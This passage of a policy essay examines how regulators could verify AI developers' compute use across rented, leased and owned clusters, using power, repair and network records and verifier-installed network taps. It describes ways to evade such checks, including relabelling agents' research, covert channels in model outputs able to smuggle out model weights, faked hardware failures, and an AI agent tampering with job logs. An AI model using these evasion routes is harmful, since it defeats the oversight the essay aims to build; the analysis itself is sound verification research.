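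The third arrangement is *leased hardware*, and its value to a verifier depends on the lessor. Anthropic has about $161.2 billion of equipment lease obligations related to the chip company Broadcom, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). A lessor that only finances chips knows how many it supplied but not what happened to them. A smaller cloud that operates the chips knows much more. Anthropic has agreed to pay Lambda $35 billion for computing at a Texas site that Hut 8 is developing, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*. If Hut 8 also runs the building, a verifier could compare three sets of records: Hut 8's power readings, Lambda's machine list and Anthropic's job log. Hut 8's and Lambda's records pass the tests of origin and control. Lambda's interest is the weak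 point, since it would have much to lose by angering such a large customer.

Announcements can make a rented site sound like an owned one. Anthropic (2025) described a $50 billion investment in data centres with the cloud company Fluidstack as "custom built for Anthropic". But Epoch AI's timeline for Fluidstack's Lake Mariner site lists Fluidstack as the hardware owner and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as users. Control of that site may be split between owner and users much as it is on other clouds.

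Finally, some companies, such as Google, are both cloud provider and developer. Google's data centres serve Google DeepMind, products such as Search, and outside cloud customers, including Anthropic. If its infrastructure staff keep the same records for DeepMind as for paying customers, those records could pass the origin test. They would fail the other two tests, because Google's executives direct both the infrastructure staff and DeepMind, and the same shareholders gain from both.

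Google could also understate DeepMind's use by attributing some of it to other parts of the company. The estimate of DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, mainly because outsiders do not know how Google divides its machines. Inspecting the work would not always show which part of the company it was for, because many systems that choose advertisements and recommendations now use large models of the same general design as chatbots. An experiment for DeepMind could therefore look like one for the advertising business.

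Google's customers can provide part of the missing check. If Google told a verifier that it had supplied 300,000 accelerators to Anthropic in a certain month, Anthropic's own machine list should show the same number. Anthropic would then be the outside record keeper for Google. Anthropic could do the same for SpaceXAI at Colossus 2, where SpaceXAI could do its own research on any machine it falsely reports as rented out. These checks cover only rented machines, so a verifier would still have only Google's word for how it divides the rest between DeepMind and Search.

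### What the verifier loses

On a rented cluster, the provider's bill shows machines that the developer leaves out of its log. A developer that owns its cluster keeps both sets of records, so it can remove machines from each. It could also hide the gap of 1.5 million accelerator-hours in the earlier example by adjusting its power readings to match its job log. No outside company bills for the hours, so no one has a financial reason to count them correctly.

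The verifier also loses an enforcer, because the owner of a cluster would have to switch off its own machines.

Other losses are smaller than they may appear. A provider's records do little to expose a developer that relabels its agents' research as customer service, so little is lost in that case when the developer owns the cluster. Separate meters inside one company still help its leaders detect an employee or an AI agent that has tampered with the job log.

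### Who else holds records

Several outside companies deal with an owned cluster in the ordinary course of business. The table lists what each could show a verifier.

| Record holder | What its records could show | How coarse they are | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | That a site exists, and how much electricity it used | One total for the site, including cooling | The site may generate some of its own power |
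| Landlord | Power use, entries, perhaps deliveries | A building or hall, not a job | It may depend on one tenant |
| Network carrier | Volume of data entering and leaving | A total for each line, nothing about traffic inside the site | The developer can send meaningless data |
| Chip maker | How many chips it sold, of what type and to whom | A count at delivery, with no information on use | Chips may pass through other firms, or the maker may belong to the developer's group |
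| Maintenance contractor | Faults, replaced parts, perhaps serial numbers | Individual machines, but only those that fail | The developer may do its own repairs |

The power company's records are hard to falsify, but they are a poor measure of computing. Epoch AI puts a site's total power at 20 to 50 per cent above that of its computing equipment. At Prometheus, the equipment needs about 0.88 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would need about 88 megawatts, and the whole site between 105 and 132. The 1.5 million missing accelerator-hours in the example correspond to only 1.8 megawatts, so the verifier would have to know the site's overhead to within about 2 per cent to notice them. The records would still be good evidence that a site was shut down, or that a supposed warehouse used as much electricity as a small city.

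The carrier's records can help check claims about customer service, because answers to customers have to leave the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts the packaging around each token at about 200 bytes when a service streams its answers word by word. The developer in the earlier example declared enough customer service for about 70 trillion tokens a month, which would average 43 gigabits a second of outgoing traffic. The 45 trillion tokens on its invoices would average 28. A carrier could see the difference, but the developer could make it up by sending meaningless data, since one ordinary 100-gigabit line has enough capacity for the extra traffic.

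Repair records could help show whether a developer has declared all its accelerators. Using Meta's figures for a large training run, *Fingerprinting* estimates about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators running all month would have about 1,440 failures, and one of 80,000 would have about 1,150. If the developer declared only 80,000 of its 100,000 accelerators, the contractor's log would contain about 290 more failures than expected, far more than chance would explain. However, the verifier would need a reliable failure rate for that type of chip and that kind of work, and Meta's run involved a single older generation of chip.

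Chip makers offer the best count of how many machines a developer could have. But they often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, so the final owner may not appear in their records. Google designs its own chips with Broadcom's help, so it is partly its own chip maker. Broadcom also has a financial interest in Anthropic through its leases.

Satellite images can supplement all these records by helping to find undeclared sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes counting the fans on cooling units in a photograph of Abilene, but cautions that it may remain unclear who owns the chips and who uses them.

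### Recreating the provider inside the company

A law could require a developer to put its data centres in a separate operating unit with its own managers, meters and records. The developer's research staff would request machines from the unit as a cloud customer does. The unit would then keep its records separately from the research staff, as a cloud provider does. This would also make some deceptions harder, such as a research team hiding work from the company's leaders.

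If a developer set up a separate unit to run its cluster and keep the records, the unit would still belong to the same group. The parent could replace the unit's managers or order them to change a record, and any gain from hidden research would go to the same shareholders. A regulator could appoint the unit's auditor and require daily hashes of its records, but neither measure would stop the two parts of the company from agreeing on false entries in advance.

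In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed a simpler rule that treats internal supply as provision to a customer. Google's infrastructure staff would then have the same duties towards DeepMind as towards Anthropic. They would identify DeepMind as a user, record its accelerator-hours and report its large training runs. Companies would not need to reorganise, and the figures would take the same form for every developer. A false report would also be an offence by the company, even if the research was legal.

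But the rule requires a report without giving anyone an incentive to make it correct. Google would lose no money by undercounting DeepMind's hours, unless DeepMind had a real contract with Google and paid real bills. The rule would also have to cover a developer's total use, because the proposal's high threshold for single runs would miss agents' small experiments.

### Equipment that the verifier installs

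The third substitute replaces the provider's meters with the verifier's. The best-developed designs use *network taps*, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. *Fingerprinting*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a tap for the lines that connect a data centre to the outside world. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds the later stages, in which the two sides examine samples of the traffic. Cankaya wrote this paper and is the first author of *Fingerprinting*, so the two are parts of one research programme. The combined process works as follows.

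1. The two sides put a group of accelerators behind an *air gap*, meaning that no connection joins them to the outside except a few monitored cables. A group used for inference can be as small as a few hundred accelerators.
2. A gateway on each cable removes places where the developer could hide a message. It overwrites fields in the data packets whose exact values do not matter, using random numbers to which both sides have contributed. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no signal.
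3. The verifier's tap calculates a hash for each batch of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter in the outgoing fibre gives the developer an identical copy. The developer recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
4. The developer keeps the original data. It also writes a *manifest*, a list of what each series of hashes covers, such as the answer to a particular request.
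5. Later, the verifier chooses hashes at random. The developer enters the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre.
6. That group contains at least three separate systems: one that the developer trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each checks the data against the hashes and the manifest. Each then reruns the calculation with the declared model and settings, and checks the content against the agreed rule.
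7. The systems compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves the sealed group and goes to both sides.

Cankaya distinguishes three ways the process can fail. If the developer cannot produce the data, or the data do not match the hash, the developer has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the developer may have lied or the equipment may be faulty, so an investigation follows. If the three systems disagree, no result is released and the disagreement needs investigating.

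Sampling reduces the work of checking records. If a developer misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record about 96 per cent of the time, however many records there were.

These taps could provide evidence that a cloud provider's records lack, because the stored traffic includes the text of requests and answers. Cankaya considers an approved model doing forbidden work the hardest violation to detect and designs the system around it. An example would be a developer labelling AI agents' research as customer service. A sampled record might then contain an agent's plan for an experiment, which the sealed computers could flag without showing the text to the verifier.

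A tap at the edge of the data centre, as in *Fingerprinting*, misses an agent whose model and experiments run on the same site. Taps around each small group of accelerators would capture the agent's text whenever it passed between groups. Capturing training is harder because it requires either a much larger group or taps on the very fast links between accelerators. Cankaya leaves open whether such taps are practical at scale.

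*Fingerprinting* acknowledges that its tap does not directly prevent hidden work but is meant to make the results hard to get out. Small variations in a model's answers could still carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token after the verifier's checks. On 200,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is as much as 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making AI calculations exactly repeatable would shrink this channel.

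Research findings are far smaller than models. A ten-page summary of which experiments worked contains about 30,000 characters, or 240,000 bits, and would take less than a hundredth of a second to send at that speed. The paper also considers a much slower channel, in which the developer fakes hardware failures to send about 1,000 bits a day. A paragraph of findings could get out that way in about a week. The method is thus much better at stopping a secretly trained model from leaving than at stopping findings, which a limit on agents' research is partly meant to restrict.

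The design also requires guards and inspections, since a hidden radio, or signals sent through the power line, would bypass the tap. No one has yet built and tested the whole system. *Fingerprinting* predicts that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but this is a requirement, not an estimate. The working paper also invites experts to find its mistakes and lists basic open questions, such as how to supply the taps with power securely.

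### Studies that assume a hostile state

Most research on verifying AI treaties considers a harder case than a dishonest company. Cankaya assumes that a government and all its domestic companies cooperate to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) looks for methods that would work against states determined to hide violations. If the state can order a cloud provider to lie, it matters little whether the developer rents its cluster or owns it.

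*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance by itself. Cloud providers' records are not one of the six, but the paper gives providers a supporting role in reporting violations.

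Scher and Thiergart similarly propose a register of chip activities that does not depend on a cloud provider's honesty. Harack and colleagues, in a 2025 study that *Fingerprinting* cites, propose "digital perimeters" that record a cluster's traffic in a form the operator cannot later change. Any of these measures could be used as easily on an owned cluster as on a rented one.

These methods are less ready for use than a provider's billing system. The study of the six layers concludes that a determined cheat could probably evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need much less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A domestic regulator could start with a cloud provider's records if it trusts the provider more than it would trust a rival state, but two rival states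 would gain much less from those records.

None of the equipment would reveal a site that the verifier did not know about. The power company, the chip maker and satellite images are the most important sources for finding such a site.

### Whether reporting duties push developers towards ownership

If a law required cloud providers to report their customers' accelerator-hours but did not cover clusters that developers own, a developer could avoid the reports by moving its research to its own machines. The law might then reduce the cloud use that its reporting depends on.

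Anthropic has started this move without any such law, because it wants to cut costs and depend less on competitors. It spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, about half of it on expensive rented capacity such as SpaceX's, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Sending a monthly report would cost very little by comparison.

One of Anthropic's stated reasons gives the objection some support. According to Forlini, the company warns investors that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into how its business runs and use it to compete. A provider's records are useful to a verifier because the provider can see into its customer's business, and Anthropic already counts that as a disadvantage of renting. Requiring providers to pass the information to a government would add to the disadvantage.

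Developers could not quickly move to their own clusters. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's contractual obligations cannot be cancelled or must be paid whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Observer. An exception is its agreement with SpaceX, which it can largely cancel with 90 days' notice. New sites also take time to build. Crews began levelling the ground at River Bend in February 2026, and the data centre will not open until 2027. A verifier would probably notice a large move in advance from construction and companies' filings.

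A more serious problem is that developers planning to break a limit would have a strong reason to move to their own clusters, while honest developers have little reason to rebuild their operations to avoid a report. Cloud records would then come mostly from honest developers. A developer planning a violation might need to move only part of its research, because the small experiments of AI agents do not require a giant cluster.

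If owned clusters carried the same duties, as Heim and colleagues proposed, owning would no longer save paperwork, but a developer that wanted to cheat could still write its own reports. A regulator could instead require more of developers that own their machines. They would have to accept the verifier's meters and, once taps work, those too, while developers that rent would let an auditor read their provider's records. Renting would then be less intrusive, so the rule would discourage ownership instead of rewarding it. For Anthropic Direct, the regulator could also place duties on the partners that manage the buildings, though their records would cover power and access, not the work done on the chips.
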